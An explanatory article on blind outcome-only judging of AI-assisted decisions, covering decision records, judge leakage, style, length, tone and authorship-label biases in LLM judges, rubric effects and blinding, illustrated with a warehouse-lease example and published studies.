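# Blind outcome-only judging of AI-assisted decisions

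## What an AI-assisted decision leaves behind for a judge to score

Blind outcome-only judging measures whether an AI system helps people make better decisions. A judge scores what people decided without reading their conversations with the system or knowing which system, if any, they consulted. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys finding that one in six American adults asks a chatbot about health at least once a month, and the organisations that build or buy such tools want to know whether they help. How well a conversation reads can be a poor guide to the quality of the decision that follows it, even though conversations are the easiest evidence to collect and the most tempting to grade.

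An AI-assisted decision is a choice that a person makes after consulting an AI system. For example, someone might describe a headache to a chatbot and then decide whether to call an ambulance. A program that approves loans by itself doesn't make AI-assisted decisions, because no person has the final say.

### The set-up

To find out whether an assistant helps, researchers give many people the same decision and randomly assign each person to one condition, or arm: help from assistant X, help from assistant Y, or no AI help. Random assignment spreads careful and careless people roughly evenly across the arms, so the assistant is the most likely cause of any sizeable difference in how well people decide. A judge then scores each case. The judge may be a person, such as a doctor, or an LLM judge, which is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that researchers prompt to return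 a score. Blinding means keeping the judge from knowing which arm a case came from.

Bean's team ran a study of this kind with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one of ten medical scenarios, chose a course of action on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and listed the conditions that had led to the choice. Participants in three arms had a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). Those in the fourth could use whatever they would use at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had drawn up the list of relevant conditions.

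Suppose a charity manager has to choose one of three warehouse leases, A, B or C, from a long dossier. Given everything in the dossier, the expected costs are 400, 430 and 520 thousand euros respectively, so A is the best choice and C is the worst by a wide margin. The manager can use one of two AI assistants. One replies in plain conversation, while the other prints headings for options, trade-offs and risks and fills in the text under each. In an experiment, two hundred managers receive the same dossier, and a coin toss decides which assistant each of them uses.

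### Four things to put in front of the judge

Each manager leaves behind a transcript of the full exchange with the assistant. The transcript contains by far the most information of anything left to score, but it is also where the two arms differ most visibly, since one arm's transcripts are full of headings and the other's have none. A more basic problem is that the transcript ends before the decision. In Bean and colleagues' study, the chatbots mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, depending on the model, but the people who held those conversations named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. A judge who searched the transcripts for a relevant condition would have credited the assistants with about twice the success that their users achieved. That judge also couldn't have compared the chatbots with the fourth arm, which had no chatbot transcripts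 and whose members had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the chatbot users. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may do better with the public, but the gap between what a conversation contains and what a person takes from it is still a reason to score the latter directly.

A decision record is a short, fixed-format statement of what the person decided, the facts they relied on and how confident they were. It leaves out the conversation with the AI. For the warehouse it might have three lines: lease A; lowest total cost once repairs are included; 70% confident. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that used a similar record with 50 physicians, half of whom had access to GPT-4 on top of their usual resources. Every physician filled in the same grid for each patient case: three candidate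 diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps. Two scorers who did not know which arm the physician was in graded each grid independently, with up to two points for the final diagnosis and further points for the reasoning. The median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it, and the estimated difference of 2 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. The researchers also saved the chatbot transcripts and used them in the published results to confirm that physicians in the chatbot arm had used it, but the scorers graded only the grids.

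Goh's team said they used the grid because diagnostic accuracy alone is a shallow measure. The advantage of a record over a bare choice is that it preserves some of the reasoning. The disadvantage is that people write it in their own words or in words they have picked up from the assistant, so it can also preserve some of the assistant's style.

The bare choice is only the decision itself, such as "lease B" or a tick beside "call an ambulance". It contains almost nothing that a judge could find attractive, and it can often be scored against an answer key instead of by a judge. Bean's team marked each course of action by whether it matched the three doctors' answer. But if the key only separates right from wrong, leases B and C fail equally, although one is expected to cost 30 thousand euros more than the best lease and the other 120 thousand more. A bare choice also doesn't show whether a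 manager worked out that A was cheapest or guessed.

The last item is the realised outcome, which is what happened after the decision, including any effects of luck. For the charity, this is the warehouse's total cost by the end of the lease. In medicine, it may be whether treatment failed within 14 days, the main measure in a Kenyan trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

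### Two readings of "outcome-only"

The phrase "outcome-only" covers two practices. A judge can score the decision alone, asking whether lease A was the right one to sign given the dossier, or wait and score what followed from it. Suppose a flood hits warehouse A and the manager who chose it ends up paying 560 thousand euros, while a manager who chose C has no incidents and pays 500 thousand. The manager who chose A did better if the judge scores the decision alone, but worse if the judge scores what followed.

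Part of the confusion comes from testing software agents, where the two readings nearly coincide. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, defines the outcome of a test as the final state of the environment. If an agent says at the end of the transcript that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. The guide advises grading what an agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents often find valid routes that a test's designers did not foresee. It also tells engineers to read transcripts regularly to check the graders. A booking agent's act and its result arrive together, whereas the cost of a lease takes years to become clear, and much happens in those years that no manager could have known in advance.

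Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, give the first reading a precise form. A decision problem, in their definition, has an uncertain state of the world θ, a signal that carries information about θ, a set of possible actions, and a scoring rule S(a, θ) that assigns a score to each action in each state. From the signal, a rational agent forms beliefs q about the state. The best action is then the one with the highest expected score under those beliefs:

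a_opt = argmax over a of E[S(a, θ)], with θ drawn from q.

In the warehouse case, the state is how repairs, rents and floods turn out, the signal is the dossier plus whatever the assistant added, the actions are the three leases, and the score is negative cost. Their own example is a study in which people see a weather forecast and decide whether to take an umbrella. The researcher should ask whether each choice maximised expected utility given the forecast, so taking an umbrella on a day that stayed dry isn't necessarily a mistake.

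The definition also requires that participants know how the researchers will score them and have enough information to work out the best action in principle. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of these, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants a well-defined problem in at least one condition. The warehouse study would have the same flaw as the other 29 if managers had to guess that only cost counted. A manager who chose C because the volunteers live nearby would then be solving a different problem, and might be solving it correctly.

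Here "outcome-only" means that the judge doesn't see the transcript. Each use of the term specifies whether the judge scores the decision or the realised outcome. "Decision quality" always means how good the choice was given what the person could have known when making it. How much luck can make decision quality and the outcome differ, and how to express a shortfall such as B's 30 thousand euros as regret, are separate subjects.

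### Judge leakage

Suppose now that the judge reads the transcripts after all, and gives the managers with the headings assistant higher marks. They may have decided better. Or the judge may have liked the headings. Judge leakage is any effect of the arm on the score that does not pass through the quality of the decision. A simple model separates the parts:

score = a × quality + b × style + c × arm + noise

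Quality is decision quality. Style stands for the features of a text that can change while its claims and the decision stay the same, such as markup, length, tone, order and stock phrases. Arm is 1 for the headings assistant and 0 for the plain one. The coefficient a is the judge's response to better decisions, b the response to style, and c whatever the judge adds for the arm itself, for instance because a label on the file names a well-known product. Noise is random error with an average of zero. Taking the average score in each arm and subtracting one from the other removes the noise, in expectation, and leaves the measured gap:

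gap = a × Δquality + b × Δstyle + c

where Δ is the difference between the arm averages. Only the first term is a benefit to anyone. The leak is b × Δstyle + c.

Suppose a judge marks out of ten. A decision one point better earns one point more (a = 1), and each step up a scale of visible structure earns half a point (b = 0.5). The headings assistant's transcripts sit two steps higher on that scale (Δstyle = 2). The judge does not know which arm is which and has no favourite, so c = 0. If the managers in both arms choose A, B and C in the same proportions, then Δquality = 0 and the gap is 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 + 0 = 1. The headings assistant scores one point higher, although the charities in its arm get no cheaper warehouses.

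The leak can also reverse a ranking. If the managers with the plain assistant had decided half a point better, Δquality would be −0.5, but the gap would still be +0.5 in favour of the headings. Whether b is large enough to matter with real judges is an empirical question. For LLM judges, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports style biases of 0.76 to 0.92 across five models, compared with 0.04 or less for the order in which the judge sees the answers.

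Random assignment balances the people in the two arms but does not correct the instrument that scores them. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 4*, calls the general form of this problem directed measurement error, in which the treatment affects the error in the measurement and so produces an association where there is no effect. He sees no easy cure once the data are in, but researchers can ask how large the error would have to be to explain the result away. In the warehouse study, a b of only 0.5 accounts for the full point.

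*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) documents an apparent case from a neighbouring field. Rodrigues had studied teams of three AI agents planning a trip, one of which had been fed a wrong destination. Letting all the agents read each other's messages raised the measured rate of false statements, which he took for contagion. Reading the outputs suggested that the agents were mostly reporting their teammate's error ("the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona"), and that the LLM judge had counted every mention of a wrong value as a false statement. So he split the measured gap into errors that agents asserted as their own and errors that they attributed to someone else. On the re-scored outputs, a gap of +0.1996 broke down into −0.0208 asserted, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and +0.2204 attributed.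 Rodrigues withdrew the contagion claim. He notes that the new labels also come from LLM judges, that no human has yet validated them, and that some later runs showed a small increase in asserted errors. The mechanism is still fairly clear, since sharing messages changed how often the outputs mentioned errors, and the judge's mistake grew with the number of mentions.

### What judge leakage is not

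Ordinary judge error is the noise term, and it averages out with more data. If each score carries random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the gap has a standard error of about 0.28 with 100 managers per arm and about 0.03 with 10,000. A leak of one point stays at one point, so a larger study only makes the false benefit look more certain. *Effects of differential measurement error in self-reported diet* found a similar contrast. In its scenarios, purely random error left the estimated treatment effect unbiased but more variable. When the error differed by time or by treatment, 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect as little as 0.6% of the time.

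A judge can therefore be consistent without being good. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a verdict should stay the same when only the surface of a text changes, and should change when the substance does. In the terms of the model, b and c should be near zero and a should not. A judge who gives every manager a seven meets the first requirement but can't distinguish good decisions from bad ones. In the paper's experiments, seven LLM judges had to decide whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. When set to be steady under harmless edits, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of those edits, but they changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that altered what a claim covered or how firmly it was stated. Removing leakage is not enough, because when a is small, a real improvement in decisions barely changes the score.

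"Leakage" has an older meaning in machine learning, where it means that test questions ended up in a model's training data. This kind of leakage affects the decisions rather than the judging. If the warehouse dossier and its solution had been in an assistant's training data, its users would choose lease A more often, and the judge would be right to reward them. But it would be a mistake to expect the same help with the next dossier. Goh and colleagues guarded against this by using patient cases that had never been public. They also blinded the scorers, which addresses leakage to the judge.

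A third use of "leakage" is closer. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM judges favour models that learned from data produced by the judge itself or by a related model. The paper's term refers only to that relationship. In a comparison of assistants, a judge related to only one of them could give that arm an undeserved bonus, which would also be part of the judge leakage.

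Style is hardest to separate from quality when it improves the decision. Headings for options, trade-offs and risks may lead a manager to compare repair costs that he would have overlooked in the dossier after a plain chat. If so, the improvement appears in Δquality, and the part of the score that reflects it is not a leak. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, faced this problem on a public website where visitors vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They added length and markup to the regression that turns votes into rankings, an early version of the b × style term, and several models changed places. They also warned that length may correlate with quality, since a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better. Votes alone cannot show how much of the reward for length is deserved, because the data contain no separate measure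 of quality.

An AI-assisted decision supplies that separate measure. Suppose the headings raise decision quality by 0.6 points and the judge's taste for them is unchanged. The gap is then 0.6 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.6 points. Using the expected costs in the dossier to score the leases that the managers signed would recover the 0.6.

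## How transcript style gets into the score

The judge in the warehouse example added half a point for each step of visible structure, but that number was only an illustration. Researchers have measured how real judges respond to such features, mostly by asking a judge which of two answers to the same question is better. The answers are short, and nobody makes a decision after reading them, so these tests are better evidence of which features judges favor or penalize than of how many points a full transcript would gain or lose.

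### Markup

Soumik used pairs of answers in which neither deserved to win. The pairs covered 50 questions on mathematics, coding, creative writing, general facts and following instructions. For each question a language model produced the same content in two forms: plain prose, and markdown, the notation that chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. Since only the form differed, the correct verdict was always "tie". Five LLM judges compared the pairs between April and June 2025, and Soumik summarised their errors in a signed bias score:

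bias = P(prefers the answer with the feature) − P(prefers the other answer)

A judge scores +1 if it always picks markdown, and 0 if it always calls a tie or errs equally often in both directions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of +0.76 could mean 88 verdicts in 100 for markdown and 12 for prose, or 76 for markdown and 24 ties. The same formula was used for length, with the longer answer counted as the one that has the feature.

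| Judge | Bias towards markdown | Preferred markdown, on a sample of 30 pairs | Bias towards longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | 73% | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% | −0.04 |
| Two human annotators | – | 57% | – |

A preference for markdown would be reasonable if markdown made the answers easier to use. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 of the pairs, in random order and with the formatting displayed, and chose the answer they would rather read. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%. They agreed on 53% of the pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. Four of the five LLM judges chose markdown far more often on the same pairs. The exception was GPT-4o, which scored +0.13 on the signed scale for this sample, compared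 with +0.14 for the two people together.

The human baseline is weak because it comes from only two readers, one of them the paper's author. Soumik puts the margin of error at about 13 percentage points, so the true human rate could be as high as 70%. That would still be well below the rates for the two Gemini models and Claude, but only slightly below Llama's.

The range of 0.76 to 0.92 in the previous section comes from the first version of the paper, and the scores in the table replace it. In the first version, the markdown answer always came first, so the scores could not separate a bias toward markdown from a bias toward the first answer. The revision adds a mirrored copy of every pair and averages the two results. If m is the markdown bias and s is the bias toward the first answer, the score is m + s in the original order and m − s in the mirrored order, so the average is m. A judge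 that scored 0.8 in the original order and 0.2 in the mirrored order would have a markdown bias of 0.5 and a position bias of 0.3.

The same five judges had a position bias of at most 0.04, but Soumik measured it on pairs of identical answers, which a judge can call a tie. Position can have a larger effect when the answers look different. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the order of answers that differed and did not let the judges call a tie. With a May 2024 release of GPT-4o, swapping the answers changed 21 more verdicts per 100 than repeating the same prompt did. Moving an answer to second place lowered the rate at which GPT-4o chose it by 22 or 23 percentage points. If the markdown answer always came first, a judge with this bias would have appeared to favor markdown much more than it did.

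The averages also hide large differences between subjects. Claude Sonnet 4 scored +1.00 on mathematics and on factual questions, meaning it chose markdown every time, but 0.00 on creative writing. GPT-4o preferred prose for coding (−0.15) and creative writing (−0.45). Each of these figures rests on only 20 comparisons. Soumik grants that headings and lists may help with technical material, so some of the preference there could be deserved. Advice about leases, with its costs and repair dates, is more like factual questions than stories, and most of the judges preferred markdown most strongly on factual and technical questions.

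### Length

To test the effect of length, Soumik paired answers averaging 64 words with expanded versions averaging 178 words. The expanded versions elaborated but added no new facts, so "tie" was again the correct verdict. Three judges leaned towards the longer version, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter one (see table).

In another 25 pairs the longer answer was better. Soumik took thorough answers of about 485 words and cut each off at a sentence boundary after roughly 40% of its length. The complete version won 88% to 100% of the time, depending on the judge. Claude and GPT-4o could therefore recognise missing content without rewarding filler, and a judge that ignored length altogether would lose useful information. But that information would be about the transcript. If the headings assistant prints 300 extra words about repairs and the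 manager skips them, the transcript is more complete but the decision is the same.

The judges of 2026 lean the other way. Lukassen and colleagues ran the tests of CALM, a benchmark of judge biases, on five recent models: two from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5), Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol. For comparison they added GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Each item consists of a question with a better and a worse answer. The researchers change one feature of one answer and see whether the verdict changes. Because judges sometimes change their minds for no reason, they also send the unaltered prompt twice and subtract:

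excess = share of verdicts changed by the feature − share changed by mere repetition

If a judge changes 26 in 100 verdicts when an answer gains a feature and 10 in 100 when nothing has changed, the excess is the difference, 16 in 100. The researchers call an excess a bias only when its whole 95% confidence interval is above 5 in 100.

They also add features to the better answer as well as the worse one. A judge that marks down padding looks accurate if the padding is always on the worse answer, so its bias causes visible errors only when the better answer is padded. The next table gives the share of verdicts for the better answer in each case.

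| Feature added | Judge | No feature | On the worse answer | On the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 2026 LLM judges (median) | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Padding | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| Emotional tone | 2026 LLM judges (median) | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| Emotional tone | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 82% | 71% |
| Invented citation | 2026 LLM judges (median) | 67% | 89% | 31% |
| Invented citation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% |

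GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding and all five newer judges penalised it, although every judge had instructions to disregard length. GPT-4o was again nearly neutral. Padding in a chat doesn't change the outcome of the decision, such as the cost of a lease, so the newer judges' penalty is defensible only as a rating of the answer's prose, which redundant sentences make a little worse to read.

In the previous section's model, the sign of b for length depends on the judge. The older judge would score a wordy assistant too high and the newer ones would score it too low, and either error is judge leakage. A correction that researchers estimated with one judge can therefore make the scores less accurate when they upgrade to the next.

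### Tone and rhetoric

Tone has the largest effect in the table. A language model rewrote one answer in each pair to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful without changing its final result. When the better answer was the one rewritten, the median 2026 judge chose it 30% of the time, and GPT-6.1 Sol's rate fell from 94% to 18%. The median judge kept 20% of its verdicts when the better answer was made angry, the lowest of the four tones, and 56% when it was made cheerful, the highest.

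Some of that fall may be fair, because both answers in these items reach the correct result and the better one is only clearer and more coherent. An outburst about the cruelty of arithmetic also makes an answer less clear. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only rewrites with clarity held constant could show how much of the fall is due to tone. The figures show that tone can outweigh everything else in a close comparison. But few assistants write like this, and the four tones did not include the calm confidence of an ordinary chatbot, so the figures don't measure the effect of sounding confident.

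The researchers also attached an invented book, web address or quotation to one of the answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the answer with the citation, as the judges in the original CALM study had done, but the other six judges penalised it. When the citation was on the better answer, the median 2026 judge was right 31% of the time, down from 67%. When it was on the worse answer, the figure rose to 89%, but this doesn't show better judgement, because the verdict followed the citation and not the quality of the answers. The judges may be right to distrust an answer with a fake citation, especially since some of the citations were implausible. A separate test would be needed to find out whether they also penalise real sources, such as a page reference to the warehouse dossier.

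The study was mainly about typed decision models, judges that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. A 2026 LLM judge costs about 37 times as much. Tone and the order of the answers affected the judgments of all eight typed decision models in the study, and each model was biased in three to eight of the twelve tests.

In most tests, 30% of the verdicts that a model gave with less than 60% confidence flipped when a feature changed, compared with 3% of those it gave with more than 90% confidence. The exceptions were emotional tone and a citation on the better answer, which overturned even confident verdicts. A trial of two good assistants will produce many close calls, so irrelevant features will have the most influence where researchers need the judge to tell the assistants apart.

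A second judge of a different type offers little protection, because two judges that share a weakness will often agree on the wrong answer. In pairs made up of a typed decision model and a 2026 LLM judge, when one judge changed its verdict on a prompt, the other also changed its verdict 27% of the time on average, compared with 10% when the first did not (counting each pair in both directions).

None of the twelve tests covered markup, so they don't show whether the judges of 2026 still favour headings. Earlier work that Lukassen and colleagues cite provides one hint. Jev, one of the eight typed decision models, did not prefer the longer of two answers, but its accuracy fell by 8.8 percentage points when the worse answer was written more elaborately.

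### Labels of authorship

A label can change a score even when the text stays the same. This effect is the c term of the model. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) used 100 pairs of explanations from an online forum and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, they added a sentence giving each text a supposed author, such as a human, an expert or a language model, or a supposed date, such as 1950 or 2025. They then swapped the labels and asked the same judge again.

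GPT-4o chose the first explanation 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other was labeled 1950. When only the labels were swapped, it chose the same explanations 42% of the time, so at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed with the label. Authorship labels had smaller effects on the explanations but larger ones on the stories. GPT-4o chose the first story 16 percentage points more often when it was labeled as written by a human and the other as written by a language model than when the labels were reversed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the difference was 22 points.

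The judge models also had to give a reason for each verdict. None of the reasons mentioned a label. They were about the clarity, fluency or completeness of the text, even for verdicts that reversed when the labels were reversed.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and to labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Its GPT-4o figures for dates are the same as the earlier paper's, so it is not an independent replication. The strongest effect was Qwen3-235B's shift of 74 points towards stories by "educated" authors, and education appeared in 13% of its reasons. Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points towards stories with a recent date, but the date never appeared in its reasons. Gender labels had no consistent effect on any judge, with shifts between −6 and +4 points.

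Two judges sometimes mentioned the label in their reasons. On the factual explanations, 57% of Qwen3's reasons and 46% of Gemma 3's referred to the date. Their verdicts still moved by 32 and 37 points, so mentioning the label did not prevent it from affecting them. Qwen3 also mentioned the ethnicity label in 46% of its reasons on the explanations, but those verdicts moved by only 3 points.

Evaluators often read a sample of a judge's reasons to check whether it is judging properly, but these results limit what they can learn that way. A judge might write that the manager whose assistant used headings "weighed the risks more thoroughly" either because it found better reasoning or because it favored the headings and came up with a plausible explanation afterwards. A judge's explanations can expose a bias if they mention it, but they cannot prove that the judge is unbiased. To test for a bias,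 researchers have to vary the suspected feature and see whether the verdict changes.

Shifts averaged 23 points on the stories and 18 on the factual explanations, and judges mentioned the labels in 2% of their reasons on the stories, compared with 10% on the explanations. Rating the quality of advice without a correct answer to compare it with is more like judging the stories.

Recent LLM judges seem to resist at least one kind of label, the model name. Lukassen and colleagues replaced "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" with model names, giving the worse answer a famous current name such as Claude Opus 5.5 and the better answer an old one such as Llama-2-7B. None of the five LLM judges of 2026 showed a bias by the researchers' standard, but three of the eight typed decision models did. The prompt told all of them to ignore the names. The study did not test dates or education levels.

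### Resemblance between judge and assistant

A transcript can still carry traces of its arm after the labels are removed. Li and colleagues, whose work on related models is discussed in the previous section, show how a judge can favour an assistant without knowing which one it is. Three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3) each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained one copy of a small model, a "student", on each teacher's answers. The students then competed in pairs, with their teachers as judges.

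The researchers measured favouritism by comparing a student's win rate when its own teacher judges with its average win rate across the two teachers. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of its comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini does. The average is 50%, so the student's win rate under its own teacher is 10 points, or 20%, above the average. The preference leakage score is the mean of this relative difference for the two students in a pair.

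For student models based on Mistral-7B, the score was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, 16.4% with LLaMA and Gemini, and −0.1%, or effectively no favouritism, with GPT-4o and LLaMA. A larger student model showed the same pattern. Both large scores involve Gemini, so the effect may depend as much on how different the two teachers' outputs are as on any general tendency of judges to favour their own students.

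The effect was smaller when the judges were less closely related to the teacher models. When the researchers replaced the two teacher models as judges with closely related models, such as GPT-4 Turbo in place of GPT-4o, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9%. With more distantly related models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was 2.8%.

When asked whether an answer came from their own student, the judges did no better than chance. A simple text classifier trained for the purpose could tell the three students' answers apart 82.4% of the time. The answers therefore differed in recognisable ways, and the judges responded to something in them that they did not seem able to identify when asked.

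A judge model could have a legitimate reason to favour its student. If GPT-4o rates cautious answers highly and has taught its student to be cautious, it will rate that student highly, and caution may be a real merit. To separate style from content, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their characteristic style but keep their meaning. The favouritism score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for the GPT and Gemini pair, and from 18.8% to 14.6% for LLaMA and Gemini. Style therefore explains about half of the favouritism in the first pair and less than a quarter in the second. The remainder could come from traces of style that the rewriting missed, or from legitimate differences in the judges' standards for a good answer.

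The choice of judge is therefore part of the warehouse study's design. If the headings assistant learned its style from the same model that scores the transcripts, its arm can gain points even though the transcripts are anonymous.

### Human judges

These problems are not limited to machines, but they may be weaker in people. The two people in Soumik's study did not share the models' strong preference for markdown, and *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) by Saito and colleagues, which Lukassen and colleagues cite, found that LLM judges favour long answers more than people do.

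Style also sways human judges. Wu and Aji, in *Style over Substance* (2023), found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) found that fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and LLM judges. Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on votes by human visitors, also changed when analysts accounted for length and markup.

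Human judges also make errors, though some are harmless. A third volunteer in Soumik's study picked the first answer in all 30 pairs, with the same confidence each time, and had probably not read them. Because Soumik had randomised the order, those picks were split almost evenly, with 14 for markdown and 16 for prose. This kind of carelessness only adds noise. A careful reader who is impressed by headings biases the score, because they favour the same arm every time.

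### A rubric that repeats the assistant's headings

The last way style can get into the score is through the rubric, the list of criteria the judge has to apply. This can happen even if the judge has no preference for one style over another.

Suppose the charity's evaluators use a rubric that gives a transcript up to two points on each of four criteria: it identifies the options, weighs the trade-offs, considers the risks, and ends in a choice that follows from the discussion. These criteria are sensible, but the first three are also the headings that one of the two assistants prints in every conversation.

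Suppose two managers both choose lease A for the same reasons. The headings assistant has written, under "Risks", that unexpected costs may arise during the lease. The plain assistant has mentioned, halfway through a paragraph, that the roof of warehouse C needs replacing in the second year and that the tenant has to pay for it. The second remark is far more useful, but a judge with forty transcripts to read gives two points for the section on risks and one for the passing comment. If the same thing happens with options and trade-offs, and both transcripts get two points for the same final choice, the headings assistant scores eight out of eight and the plain assistant scores five.

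Even a judge with as little preference of its own for markdown as GPT-4o could produce this result, because the preference comes from the instructions. Adding more judges would not help, for the same reason. They would all find the headings, which are easy to spot, so their scores would agree closely. The evaluators might take that agreement as a sign that the scores are reliable. Deleting the bold type and line breaks would not be enough either if the words "options", "trade-offs" and "risks" remained for the judge to match.

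This can easily happen without any intention to cheat. A team that believes in a method for making decisions will build an assistant around it. When the same team writes a rubric for good decisions, it will describe that method again, so the rubric will measure whether the assistant followed the method.

Some evidence suggests that instructions can give a judge a preference it did not have before. Soumik compared a bare request for a verdict with a prompt that combined step-by-step reasoning and a rubric for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, and ran the combined prompt with the answers in both orders. On pairs in which one answer differed only by added filler, both judges were neutral or slightly averse to the longer answer under the bare request but favoured it under the combined prompt. GPT-4o's bias towards the longer answer rose from −0.04 to +0.28, and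 Claude Sonnet 4's from −0.12 to +0.14. Step-by-step reasoning alone had much the same effect on GPT-4o (+0.26) and a smaller one on Claude (+0.06), so the rubric was not the only cause.

Before the study begins, evaluators can test their rubric on two transcripts they write themselves. One has all three headings with only generalities under them, and the other gives the decisive facts about the leases in plain sentences. If the first scores as well as the second, the rubric is rewarding the template.

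## Hiding from the judge which arm a case came from

Two sample transcripts can show evaluators that a rubric rewards an assistant's template, but they don't protect against a judge who favours the assistant itself, perhaps because she uses it at home, or who dislikes chatbots in general. The usual precaution is to blind the judge. In the warehouse study, someone who does no scoring would delete the assistants' names from the files, give each case a random number, shuffle the two arms together, and keep the key locked away until the judge has handed in all her scores.

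### What blinding removes

Suppose the headings assistant is a famous product, and the judge gives famous products 0.8 extra points (c = 0.8). As in the earlier example, she gives the headings arm another point because she likes structure, and the managers in both arms choose equally good leases. If the files show the product names, the headings arm leads by 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 points.

The evaluators now delete the names. The judge has never used either assistant and doesn't know which one prints headings, so when the evaluators ask her to name the source of each transcript, she does no better than chance. The blinding has worked, and the 0.8 disappears. But she still sees the headings and still likes them, so the headings arm keeps a lead of one point. She could sort the transcripts into two piles without a mistake, though she couldn't say which product each pile came from.

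Blinding removes c × arm, the effect of the judge's beliefs about the source, but leaves b × Δstyle, the effect of style differences she can see on the page.

Blinding the judge also differs from blinding the participants. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) separates the two by the error each prevents. Patients and doctors who know the arm may change the care, for example by adding other treatments, while assessors who know it may measure the result differently. Nobody can blind the managers in the warehouse study, because they see the headings on their screens. If a famous name makes them read the dossier less carefully, they will sign worse leases, and the judge should score those leases lower.

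Researchers can also conceal the hypothesis, so that the judge doesn't know which assistant they expect to win. That doesn't help if the files still name the assistants, because she may have a favourite of her own. Hiding the transcript is also a separate step from hiding the arm, since a decision record labelled "assistant X" is unblinded even without the conversation. A transcript with the names removed is blinded, even though the assistant's style is visible throughout.

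### How much unblinded judges exaggerate

Medical researchers have tried to measure how assessments of patients change when the assessor knows who received the treatment. They usually use a ratio of odds ratios. A trial's odds ratio is the odds of a bad result with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so a value below 1 favours the treatment. The ratio of odds ratios is the odds ratio from unblinded assessment divided by the one from blinded assessment, so a value below 1 means that unblinded assessors made the treatment look better. Suppose blinded judges find that an AI assistant leaves the odds of a bad decision unchanged. If the ratio were 0.64, unblinded judges of the same decisions would report that the assistant cuts those odds by 36%.

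The figure of 0.64 applies to subjective outcomes and comes from *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016). It rests on a single study, and its 95% confidence interval, 0.43 to 0.96, ranges from a large exaggeration to a trivial one. However, the MetaBLIND study, cited in *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023), found no difference in treatment effects between trials with and without blinded assessors. The review by Pitre's team covers 47 studies and includes both kinds of result.

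| What researchers compared | Source | Evidence | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded and unblinded assessment within the same trials | Pitre and colleagues | 3 studies, 83 trials | 0.86 (0.81–0.92) |
| Trials with blinded assessors and trials without | Pitre and colleagues | 12 studies, 1,579 trials | 0.82 (0.71–0.96) |
| The same, adjusted for other differences between the trials | Pitre and colleagues | 1 study, 397 trials | 1.04 (0.88–1.22) |
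| Central and local reviewers in the same cancer trials: time until the cancer progresses or the patient dies | Funada and colleagues | 92 reports | 0.95 (0.91–0.98) |
| The same reviewers: share of patients whose tumours shrink | Funada and colleagues | 74 reports | 1.00 (0.91–1.09) |

(The time measure uses hazard ratios, which read the same way. For tumour shrinkage, where higher odds are better, exaggeration would give a figure above 1.)

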